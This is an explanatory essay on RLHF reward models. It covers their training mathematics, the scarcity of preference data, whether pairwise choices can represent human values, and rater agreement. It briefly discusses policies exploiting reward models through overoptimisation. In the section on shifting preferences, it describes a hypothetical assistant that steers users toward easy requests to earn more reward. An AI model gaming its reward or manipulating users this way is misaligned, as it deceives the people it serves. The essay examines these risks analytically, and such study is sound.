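# Reward models as proxies for human values: what training on limited comparisons can and cannot capture

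## What a reward model is, and two views of what it stands for

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers. It takes a prompt (such as a question or an instruction) and one possible answer, and returns a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons. People pick which of two answers to the same prompt they think is better, and training adjusts the network until the picked answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Developers then use the scores to train a second network, the language model that the public will use. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

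Language models need something like a reward model because pretraining teaches them to predict the next word across a vast body of text, which doesn't by itself make them good assistants. Developers can directly reward success on tasks with a clear check, such as getting a sum right or writing code that passes its tests. Much of what people ask for has no such check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that no program can verify a story's creativity or pacing. A person can still say which of two stories is better, and RLHF relies on that ability.

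Developers using much the same method have described the result in different terms. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put some of their main findings in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* under a heading that begins "Alignment with Human Values". At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their method fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not any broader notion of "human values".

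### How the training works

Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, a pretrained model, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers, most of them from the fine-tuned model. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six. To build the reward model, the team took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its final layer, which turns its internal state into words, with one that outputs a number.

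In the last step, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. Researchers call the language model the "policy" in this role. Contractors didn't label any of these answers because the reward model took their place. Reward models are useful because they can score millions of answers that no person will read.

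The bridge from choices to scores is an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Chess ratings use the same arithmetic, and Bai and colleagues calculate that one point of score equals about 174 Elo points.

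If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first beats the second with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and the third with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score therefore has no meaning on its own. It indicates only how an answer should fare against other answers to the same prompt, and even the highest-scoring one may be poor. Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by convention, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

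Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the network gives two answers scores of 2 and 1 and the person picked the higher-scoring one, the loss is 0.31. If the person picked the other, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores nearly three times as strongly. When people disagree about a pair, the best-fitting scores are those for which the formula reproduces the split. If 73 people in 100 choose the first answer, its best-fitting score is one point higher than the second's. So the gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one answer over the other.

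The policy's training has its own formula. Developers do not simply push for the highest score, because a policy that drifts far from ordinary answers reaches regions where the reward model has seen no comparisons, and there a higher score may stop going with better answers (overoptimisation). They subtract a penalty for drifting:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

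Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the policy's answer. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives our three answers equal chances. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives the top answer 87% and the bottom one less than 2%. There are far too many possible answers to list in practice, so PPO only approximates this solution.

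Developers usually repeat this loop. Meta's team warned in *Llama 2* (2023) that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it trained on, and gathered new comparisons from the latest version of the policy before each round. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly over about five weeks. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons in a single stage. Zhao shows in deriving it that the method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and uses the policy's change in probabilities, relative to the starting model, as the score, so the questions about scores still apply.

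### How limited the comparisons are

The best-documented figures date from 2022 and 2023. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected in 2022 amount to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, though pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Bai and colleagues used about 162,000 comparisons in the same year, and early in their project roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* in 2023.

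A recent open collection, built by Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 40,476 samples, each judged by three to five people. Its more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions, a far broader group than any of the 2022 teams had. Still, the published percentages imply only about 170 comparisons for Indonesian and about 100 for the programming language R. Newer uses of AI have even less data. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, collected to test automated judges, and describes the released part as probably the largest open set of its kind.

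The data that leading companies use today is mostly unknown. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that recent reports do not disclose how developers collected human feedback, and that model-generated data plays a growing part. In the *Preference Data* chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He writes that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data unusable.

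A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so a million choices carry at most 125 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. The network has to score any answer to any prompt using this small amount of information about people's judgement, plus some from the text of the prompts and answers and much more from the pretrained model it is built on. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's whole fine-tuning procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

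### Enough feedback, or the wrong kind of object?

The classic statement of the hopeful view is *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind paper written when the method's best-known demonstrations were still Atari games and simulated robots. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed to separate learning what to achieve, which the reward model would handle, from learning how to achieve it. They claimed that the approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", to the user's preferences and to the legal or social framework, "provided we can supply enough feedback". On this view, the reward model has no ethics of its own, and if it is trained on enough judgements from a utilitarian or a devout Catholic, it will score as that person would.

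Their case rests on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning systems had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. The second is that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it, so people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. They also argue that if any behaviour counts as aligned, then some reward function rewards only aligned behaviour, and a policy that maximises this reward will behave well. With unlimited data from the right distribution, a large enough network could learn this function, in the extreme case by storing it as a lookup table.

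The argument shows that nothing in the idea of a numerical reward rules out success, but not that success is achievable with realistic resources. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the agent's dependence on the reward model "potentially very fragile" and loopholes in the learned reward "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They also considered only one agent serving one user, and left aside whose preferences to use and how to combine them.

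*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) takes the other view. It treats the reward model as an optimisation target "rather than an accurate representation of human values". Its argument is historical. Reinforcement learning methods developed in control theory, where engineers know what counts as success, such as a physical system using the least energy. The idea that preferences can be turned into numbers came from utilitarian philosophy and economists' theory of utility. RLHF combined the two and kept the premises of both, but it is much less clear that those premises hold for open-ended language. The paper distinguishes "assumptions", which the theoretical literature states openly, from "presumptions", which practitioners make without saying so.

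| Premise, in paraphrase | Kind | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human preferences and goals exist | Assumption | Ancient philosophy |
| All of them can be quantified and measured | Assumption | Bentham's utilitarianism, early decision theory |
| A higher reward means better behaviour | Assumption | Psychology of conditioning, reinforcement learning |
| Reward maximisation problems have optimal solutions | Assumption | Optimal control |
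| Finite data suffice to reach those solutions in complex environments | Presumption | Successes of deep reinforcement learning |
| Shifts in preference over time and context do not spoil the reward as a target | Presumption | Utility theory put into practice |
| Pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values | Presumption | Data collection for RLHF |
| One model can represent many users by aggregating and comparing their utilities | Presumption | Reward model training |
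| The model's only preferences are those in the collected data | Presumption | Reward model training |
| The process extracts users' preferences uniformly | Presumption | The reinforcement learning step |

The paper does not refute these necessary premises one by one, and some look safer than others. Few people doubt that preferences exist, although the paper cites economists who treat them as a convenient device for describing habits, norms and duties. The premise that a reward model's preferences come only from the collected data looks much weaker, since every such model starts as a language model with its own leanings.

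Textbooks have since moved towards this second view. Zhao writes that a reward "is not the same thing as human values", and calls a preference objective a proxy trained from finite comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgements people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, not as ground truth. Some of the confusion comes from the word "value". Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, notes that it means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers on RLHF do not always specify which meaning they use. Chalkidis, more harshly, calls it a "weasel word" used to pass off narrow, service-oriented objectives as universal human values.

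The two positions could both be right, because DeepMind's claim depends on having enough feedback from the right distribution, whereas Lambert, Gilbert and Zick write about models trained on the feedback companies actually collect. They disagree about what more feedback would achieve. If the shortfall comes from limited data and poor generalisation, it should shrink as datasets grow and networks improve. But if pairwise choices are a poor basis for values, or if many people's preferences do not combine into one score, more comparisons will only give a more exact estimate of the wrong quantity.

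### Three things "represents" can mean

Much of the disagreement turns on what it would take for a score to represent values at all.

In the weakest sense, the score predicts which of two answers people would pick. The loss function trains for this, and there is good evidence that it works up to a point. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labellers and tested them on others. The models predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on. Guessing would give 50%, and the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that scores trained on helpfulness data matched the observed choice frequencies very well, and concluded that the scores "faithfully encode" the probability of a human preference, at least for answers like those in the training set.

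In a stronger sense, a reward model measures value, which means that differences in score have to match differences in how good the answers are by people's own standards. A model can predict choices perfectly and still fail this test. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic study often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. A reward model that scores such answers highly predicts the choice correctly but misses what those same people would presumably say they wanted. The size of the gap between scores can also mislead, because if nearly everyone prefers the answer without a spelling mistake, the formula puts the two far apart, however little is at stake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, warns that success with the same pool of labellers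 shows that the model fits their evaluations, not that those evaluations "capture what we really care about".

The strongest sense requires a score to be safe as a training target, meaning that a policy that raises it also does better by people's values, however hard developers train. The score must therefore hold up on answers that nobody has compared, including strange ones that appear only because training favors high scores. A score could measure value well across ordinary answers and still fail on those. Bai and colleagues trusted their scores within the range they had checked, but reported significant failures of robustness when training pushed towards much higher scores.

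Evidence for one sense is easy to mistake for evidence for another, and a step in the pipeline may do little damage in one sense and a lot in another. For example, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred an answer, dropped the weakest preferences, and counted the rest equally. That may do little harm if the aim is to predict choices, but it does more if the aim is to measure value, because it discards a direct report of how much better one answer seemed. Every step between what a person values and what the finished policy does has to be tested separately in all three senses.

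## Whether values can be expressed as preferences and preferences as one number

A reward model depends on two translations before anyone collects a comparison. The first turns what people value into preferences, meaning rankings of one option over another. The second turns those rankings into a single number for each option. Researchers often skip the first. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. The second translation has had an exact theory since the 1940s.

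### When a ranking fits on one scale

A person's preferences over a fixed list of answers to one prompt can be expressed as numbers, with better answers getting higher numbers, if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two answers, the person ranks one above the other or ranks them as equally good. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Any numbers in the right order will do, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 1000, 2, 1, and the sizes of the gaps have no meaning.

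Training a policy requires more than a ranking of answers, because it maximises the average score over all the answers the policy might give. An even chance of an excellent or a terrible answer therefore has to be comparable with a guaranteed mediocre one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that scores that can be averaged this way exist exactly when preferences over gambles also meet two further conditions, independence and continuity. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain these with food in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Independence means that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if you rank the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate third, some weighted coin flip between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to you as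 the banana. Together, the four conditions fix the scale except for its zero and its unit, which are also what differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Ordinary life supplies a counterexample to each condition:

- **Completeness.** Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two and yet not find them equally good. If they were equal, an extra hundred euros on one side would settle the matter, and it plainly might not.
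- **Transitivity.** A tenant compares three flats by counting which is better on more criteria. On rent the order is A, B, C; on size B, C, A; on commute C, A, B. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.
- **Independence.** A parent has one sweet and two children, and would be equally content for either child to have it. The parent still prefers to toss a coin, because that is fair. Independence rules this out, since a mixture of two equally good outcomes cannot be better than both.
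- **Continuity.** Someone prefers €1,001 to €1,000, and either to the death of their child. Continuity implies that some tiny risk of the death is worth the extra euro. Many people would deny this, though they do drive across town for a bargain.

The Bradley-Terry model bases the gaps between its scores on how reliably people choose one answer over another. Labellers never compare gambles, so even if people's preferences met all four of the theorem's conditions, the theorem would not show that the fitted scores are the right numbers to average.

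### Reward that adds up over time

In reinforcement learning, a system usually collects reward step by step and tries to maximise the sum. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising such a sum. Bowling and colleagues examined exactly when that is true and found that the four conditions are not quite enough. The conditions guarantee a number for each whole history of events, and one could define the reward for a step as the change it makes to that number. But calculating that change may require remembering everything that came before.

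For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same first step $t$ precedes two possible continuations. The strength of preference between the continuations must then be $\gamma(t)$ times what it was without that step, where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a history then breaks up neatly:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

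Here $h$ is the continuation, $u$ the value of a history and $r(t)$ the reward for the first step. Because $\gamma(t)$ can't be negative, a first step can weaken a later preference but never reverse it. Yet a promise can reverse a preference, since you may prefer an evening at home to a friend's play until you have promised to go, and then prefer the play.

The usual fix is to include the promise in the description of the current state. A reward model for a chatbot already does much of this, since it reads the prompt along with the answer, and the prompt can contain the earlier conversation. Including this history matters more when developers add up rewards over the steps of a long task. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that reward functions can encode any desired behaviour if they may depend on more than the current state. This is true but trivial,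 because one can always write a function that returns 1 for exactly the desired behaviour and 0 for everything else. Writing that function requires already knowing what the desired behaviour is.

Bowling and colleagues also answer the objection that people are not rational in this sense. They distinguish a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This defends the theorem but helps little in training a reward model, which has only the behaviour to learn from.

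### Values that resist a common scale

Incomplete preferences are a problem for reward models because a reward model can't simply record them as ties. Suppose a chatbot drafts two replies to someone who has failed an exam, one frank and one comforting. Labellers who cannot rank frankness against comfort pick each reply half the time. Someone then fixes a clumsy sentence in the frank reply. Labellers prefer the fixed version to the original 90% of the time, but they still split evenly between it and the comforting reply, because better wording doesn't resolve the conflict between frankness and comfort. A reward model that scored both frank versions equal to the comforting reply would also score them equal to each other, which contradicts the 90% preference.

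No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three figures. If the clumsy frank reply and the comforting one tie, and the repaired reply beats the clumsy one 90% of the time, it must also beat the comforting one 90% of the time. With equal numbers of judgements on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict 76% where the truth is 90%, and 64% in both places where it is 50%. The fitted model ranks the comforting reply between the two frank ones, although the labellers had no such ranking. (A population divided between lovers of frankness and lovers of comfort would give the same figures, so the data cannot distinguish a conflict inside each person from one between people.)

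Some decision theorists regard gaps in a person's preferences as errors that a rational person would remove. They argue that a trader could lead someone with such gaps through a series of swaps, each acceptable to that person, and leave them with something worse than they started with. Drawing on recent work by Elliott Thornley and others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the person can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people. The reply seems right. If so, a score that fills every gap adds preferences that people did not have and were not irrational to lack.

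Even a complete ranking omits the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it expresses only that one thing ranks above another. Helpfulness, honesty and health are "thick" concepts, which mix description with evaluation. Judging whether an act was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several such concepts, combines the results where possible, and then decides. A comparison records only the decision. Two labellers may pick the same reply, one for its accuracy and the other for its politeness, and then disagree on the next prompt where accuracy and politeness conflict.

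### Choices that don't express a want

People have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may reach for a cigarette and wish he did not want it, and a user may enjoy flattering answers while wishing she didn't. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in the 1980s that economists should take these "metapreferences" seriously, and also saw why they are hard to detect. If people always want what they would like to want, metapreferences add nothing to an account of their behaviour, and if people never do, metapreferences have no effect on it. They become visible when someone changes, as when the smoker quits. Metapreferences don't violate any of the conditions for a numerical scale, since a person can rank "enjoying flattery" against "no longer enjoying it" like any other pair of outcomes, but developers ask labellers to rank answers rather than the kinds of person they might become.

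Other choices follow a norm. Amartya Sen's example is a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl but would happily take one if there were two. These choices are inconsistent if they express only a taste for apples. One can restore consistency by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different things, which is surely right in this case. But with enough redescription any behaviour fits some ranking, and the more redescription a ranking needs, the less it explains. Judgements of other people can also follow a norm. In Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's account of law, communities enforce rules by coordinating on a shared classification of conduct as wrongful or acceptable, so someone may condemn an act that their private standard would allow because the common standard forbids it.

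Duties raise a more technical problem, because they often limit what one may do in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a taxi firm wants its trips to be as fast as possible while keeping their average energy use within a limit. Sprinting saves ten minutes and goes one unit over the limit, steady driving saves four and lands exactly on it, and crawling saves none and stays one unit under. If the firm can only sprint or drive steadily, it must drive steadily. But if traffic forces it to crawl on half of its trips, it can sprint on the other half, which saves more time than steady driving and brings the average exactly to the limit. The better choice between sprinting and steady driving now depends on what happens on other trips, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues build a similar case, and another that violates continuity. A rule never to lie, whatever the gain, also violates continuity.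 Developers can imitate this rule with a huge penalty for lying, but a large enough gain would still outweigh the penalty.

The DeepMind proposal for reward modelling described the approach as agnostic about ethics. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the view that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like afterwards. He observes that reinforcement learning maximises a total, and so suits utilitarian theories better than theories of rights. The taxi firm's case makes this concern precise. It shows that the format favours some moral views before any data are collected, but not that a reward-trained system can't respect rights in practice.

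### Preferences that move

A reward model learns from choices people made at one time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the resulting system as optimising against a "static snapshot" while the user and the world keep changing. If people merely learn new facts, a system could adjust by aiming at what they would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant this, but point to changes that don't correct an error, as when someone takes up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or adapts to an oppressive situation. Gabriel illustrates the second kind with Sen's observation that a person with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations than others". A system that followed that person's preferences would leave the deprivation in place.

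The system can also change the user's preferences itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose reward depends on the user's current request and adds up across requests. It earns more reward by steering the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy, even though the user really makes each one. Designers could tell it to respect only legitimate changes of preference, but there is no settled account of which changes are legitimate. The problem matters for an assistant that someone consults daily for years, but not much for a short exchange about a spreadsheet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption over short periods.

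### Norms suited to a role

If preferences are an unsafe thing to aim at, a developer needs something else. Gabriel distinguishes six targets, and finds a difficulty with each.

| Target | The system does what… | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | I tell it to do | Literalism, as with King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour suggests I prefer | I choose things that harm me, I have preferences about how others live, and I adapt to hardship |
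| Informed preferences | I would want if rational and informed | Knowledge and logic are compatible with cruel or self-destructive ends |
| Interests | is objectively good for me | Theft might be in my interest |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Which values, and who chooses them? |

He favours the last, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats his list and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

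Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think moral targets this broad are too abstract to build. They propose a narrower one, that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose chatbot is being a good assistant. Such an assistant does not presume to know what a person wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the person think without pretending to know which option is best. It puts the person's values ahead of their passing requests when the two conflict, and it refuses to harm others. They also propose that everyone affected should negotiate the standards.

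They argue that developers already do something like this. A labeller who judges which answer is more helpful or less harmful is judging how good an answer is of its kind, not reporting what she wants for herself. On this reading, the comparisons are evidence about a standard, and RLHF was never really a method for satisfying preferences. Several of the objections are then weaker, because it doesn't matter that the labeller has no stake in the answer or that her tastes will be different next year.

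Other objections still apply when the reward model is described as learning a standard for a good assistant. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict as badly as freedom and security, and the reward model still has to score every answer on one scale. The critics also want the standard to rest on agreement among the people affected, not on the sum of their preferences, but a company that hires labellers and writes their instructions has not obtained that agreement. A sceptic could add that a view about what makes a good assistant is just another preference. The best reply is that people can give reasons for a standard and find that they have misapplied it, whereas they can't misapply a taste for vanilla. This is a reason to write standards down and argue about them, but it doesn't show that a network trained on labellers' choices has learned the standard rather than something roughly correlated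 with it.

### What a single number is good for

One can defend numerical scores without denying any of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as the foundation of modern economics. They also accept a single reward for narrow decisions such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving maths homework, where people can readily weigh quality against cost, or correctness against length. Most comparisons between chatbot answers are plausibly of this sort. For example, choosing between code with a bug and code without one doesn't require weighing liberty against material needs.

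A more demanding precedent comes from medicine, where health economists measure treatments in quality-adjusted life years. They multiply the years a patient gains by a weight between 0 for death and 1 for full health, so ten years at 0.7 count as seven. One way to find the weight is to ask people what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living with the condition for certain. This question applies the continuity condition directly. The resulting measure doesn't capture everything that matters about a life, but it helps health services compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a cancer drug.

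RLHF, however, lacks two features of the medical case. Survey respondents there answer questions directly about gambles, which gives some reason to average their answers. A committee also weighs the resulting number alongside other considerations and can overrule it, whereas a training algorithm pushes the score up, limited only by the penalty for drifting. An incomplete summary can be useful to a committee and still be a bad sole objective, so the precedent supports using reward models to measure familiar kinds of answer much more strongly than it supports using them as training targets.

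### A reward for each value

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) keeps values separate by learning one reward function for each named value and then a set of weights for each agent. In its example of choosing a route, a short trip through a congested city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a slightly slower motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets totals of −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, and so takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient. Saying that someone "cares twice as much" about one value means nothing unless the units are known, because measuring sustainability in units twice as large would halve its scores, and the traveller would then choose the city route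 with the same weights.

The team tested the method on simulated agents, some fighting a fire and others driving through part of Shanghai's road network. They first learned the reward for each value from thousands of graded comparisons, and then inferred each agent's weights from its behaviour. The learned models predicted which of two courses of action an agent would prefer at least 95% of the time, but the inferred weights were less reliable. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, and the method returned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to nearly the same routes. The method therefore predicted choices well but got the weights behind them wrong, even under ideal conditions, with agents who really did choose by a weighted sum.

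Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to groups of people with similar weights. They assume that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means but differ over how much each one matters. That may be true of "patient autonomy" within one hospital but seems doubtful for "fairness" across a country.

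*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for language models that learns people's preferences without naming the values behind them. A network is trained on rankings from many people, each marked with an anonymous identifier, to learn features on which people's judgements vary. For a new user, the system keeps those features fixed and fits only that person's weights, using a few comparisons. The method is practical because it needs no list of values, but without one nobody can say whether a given feature stands for honesty, brevity or a preference for bullet points. Ordinary reward models seem to need some help of this kind, since *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tested what reward models encode about six dimensions of preference, found that they often have difficulty capturing several at once.

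All three methods end by multiplying scores by weights and adding them up, which again gives one number per person. A large enough gain on one value can still outweigh any loss on another, which someone who thinks the two are incommensurable would deny. To allow for incommensurable values, a system would have to keep the scores separate and rank one answer above another only when it scores higher under every reasonable weighting. The system would then often be unable to rank two answers, and a policy that must produce an answer would need another way to choose. Sometimes the policy could lay out both options and leave the decision to the user, as the good assistant would.

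## What a single comparison records

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a weekend in Lisbon for a friend who uses a wheelchair. To get a comparison, a company shows a paid rater this request and two answers. Answer A lists four places, with a note that access at two is uncertain and worth phoning ahead about. Answer B gives a timed schedule for both days and states that every stop is step-free. The rater reads both and clicks on one.

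The meaning of a labeller's choice depends on what the company told her to look for. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. The same answer might win a comparison under the first instruction but lose it under the second. The reward model learned only from choices that put helpfulness first.

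The rater can see that both answers cover the weekend and that B is better organised. If the company allows web searches, as Wang and colleagues did, she can look up whether a museum has a ramp, although checking every stop would take much longer than reading the answers. She can't find out whether a lift will be working on Saturday, or how far the friend likes to travel in a day.

The person who asked a question may know things relevant to the answer that a rater doesn't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Where people had a strong preference, a language model that could read the same facts predicted it only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. These judges were automated, but hired raters usually know even less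 about the user.

### What the click leaves out

The dataset omits the rater's reason, so nobody can tell whether she believed B's claims about access or doubted them but liked the timetable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build large preference datasets, calls it a fundamental flaw that such datasets contain both answers but don't record which difference decided the choice. Training can therefore credit any feature that sets B apart, including its length, layout and confident tone.

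The rater also can't choose an answer she never saw. The best reply might have been to ask how far the friend can comfortably travel. If both answers are bad, some forms let her say so. The form Wang and colleagues used has an option for "neither response is valid", but the team removes every sample in which anyone picks it. This keeps bad pairs out of the training data, but the reward model then never learns that those answers were bad.

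Strength of preference is easier to record. Wang and colleagues asked whether the chosen answer was slightly better, better or much better, and required a short written justification. But the ratings varied with the vendor that collected them. Whichever answer they preferred, one vendor's workers most often rated it "better", while ratings from another vendor, whose workers handled the multilingual prompts, clustered around a tie. The team suspects that the first vendor trained its workers to give stronger ratings, though easier prompts could also explain the difference. "Slightly better" from one group may therefore express as strong a preference as "better" from another.

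Disagreements between raters give some idea of which criteria decide a choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined by hand why raters had split on samples from two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs. A split could have several causes. Answer length contributed to 38% of the splits in one dataset and 44% in the other, and formatting to 20% and 32%. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14% and 24%. A comparison therefore often records a preference about length or layout, which few people would call a value.

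### How often raters agree

The labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 study agreed with each other 73% of the time. OpenAI had chosen them partly for agreeing with its researchers, using a rough cut-off of 75%. A separate group who skipped this screening agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77.3%. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers also agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

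Recent figures for agreement between raters vary too much to show a trend. In *TaP* (2025), which tests a way to generate preference data automatically, people choosing between A, B and a tie agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), raters comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the rest, one rater called a tie and the other didn't. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) measures agreement on dementia-care dialogues with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.52 across 400 pairs and 0.78 on some of the easier ones.

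Published agreement can also look high because researchers removed disagreement from the data. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890, weighted so that opposite verdicts count more heavily than small differences. Before calculating it, they kept only the three ratings of each pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. Suppose five raters score a pair −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, where negative numbers favour Answer A. The procedure keeps the three negative ratings, records that A is better, and deletes the ratings from both people who preferred B, one of them strongly. Zhang and colleagues, who did not filter ratings this way, found weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 in their two datasets.

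Removing dissenters from the data makes sense if they made mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls such disagreement noise and distinguishes it from signal, which is disagreement that arises when a task draws on people's beliefs and experiences. Filtering on the numbers alone can't separate the two.

People also change their judgments. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had originally found one answer much better, and 59% where they had found it slightly better, which isn't far above the 50% expected by chance. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

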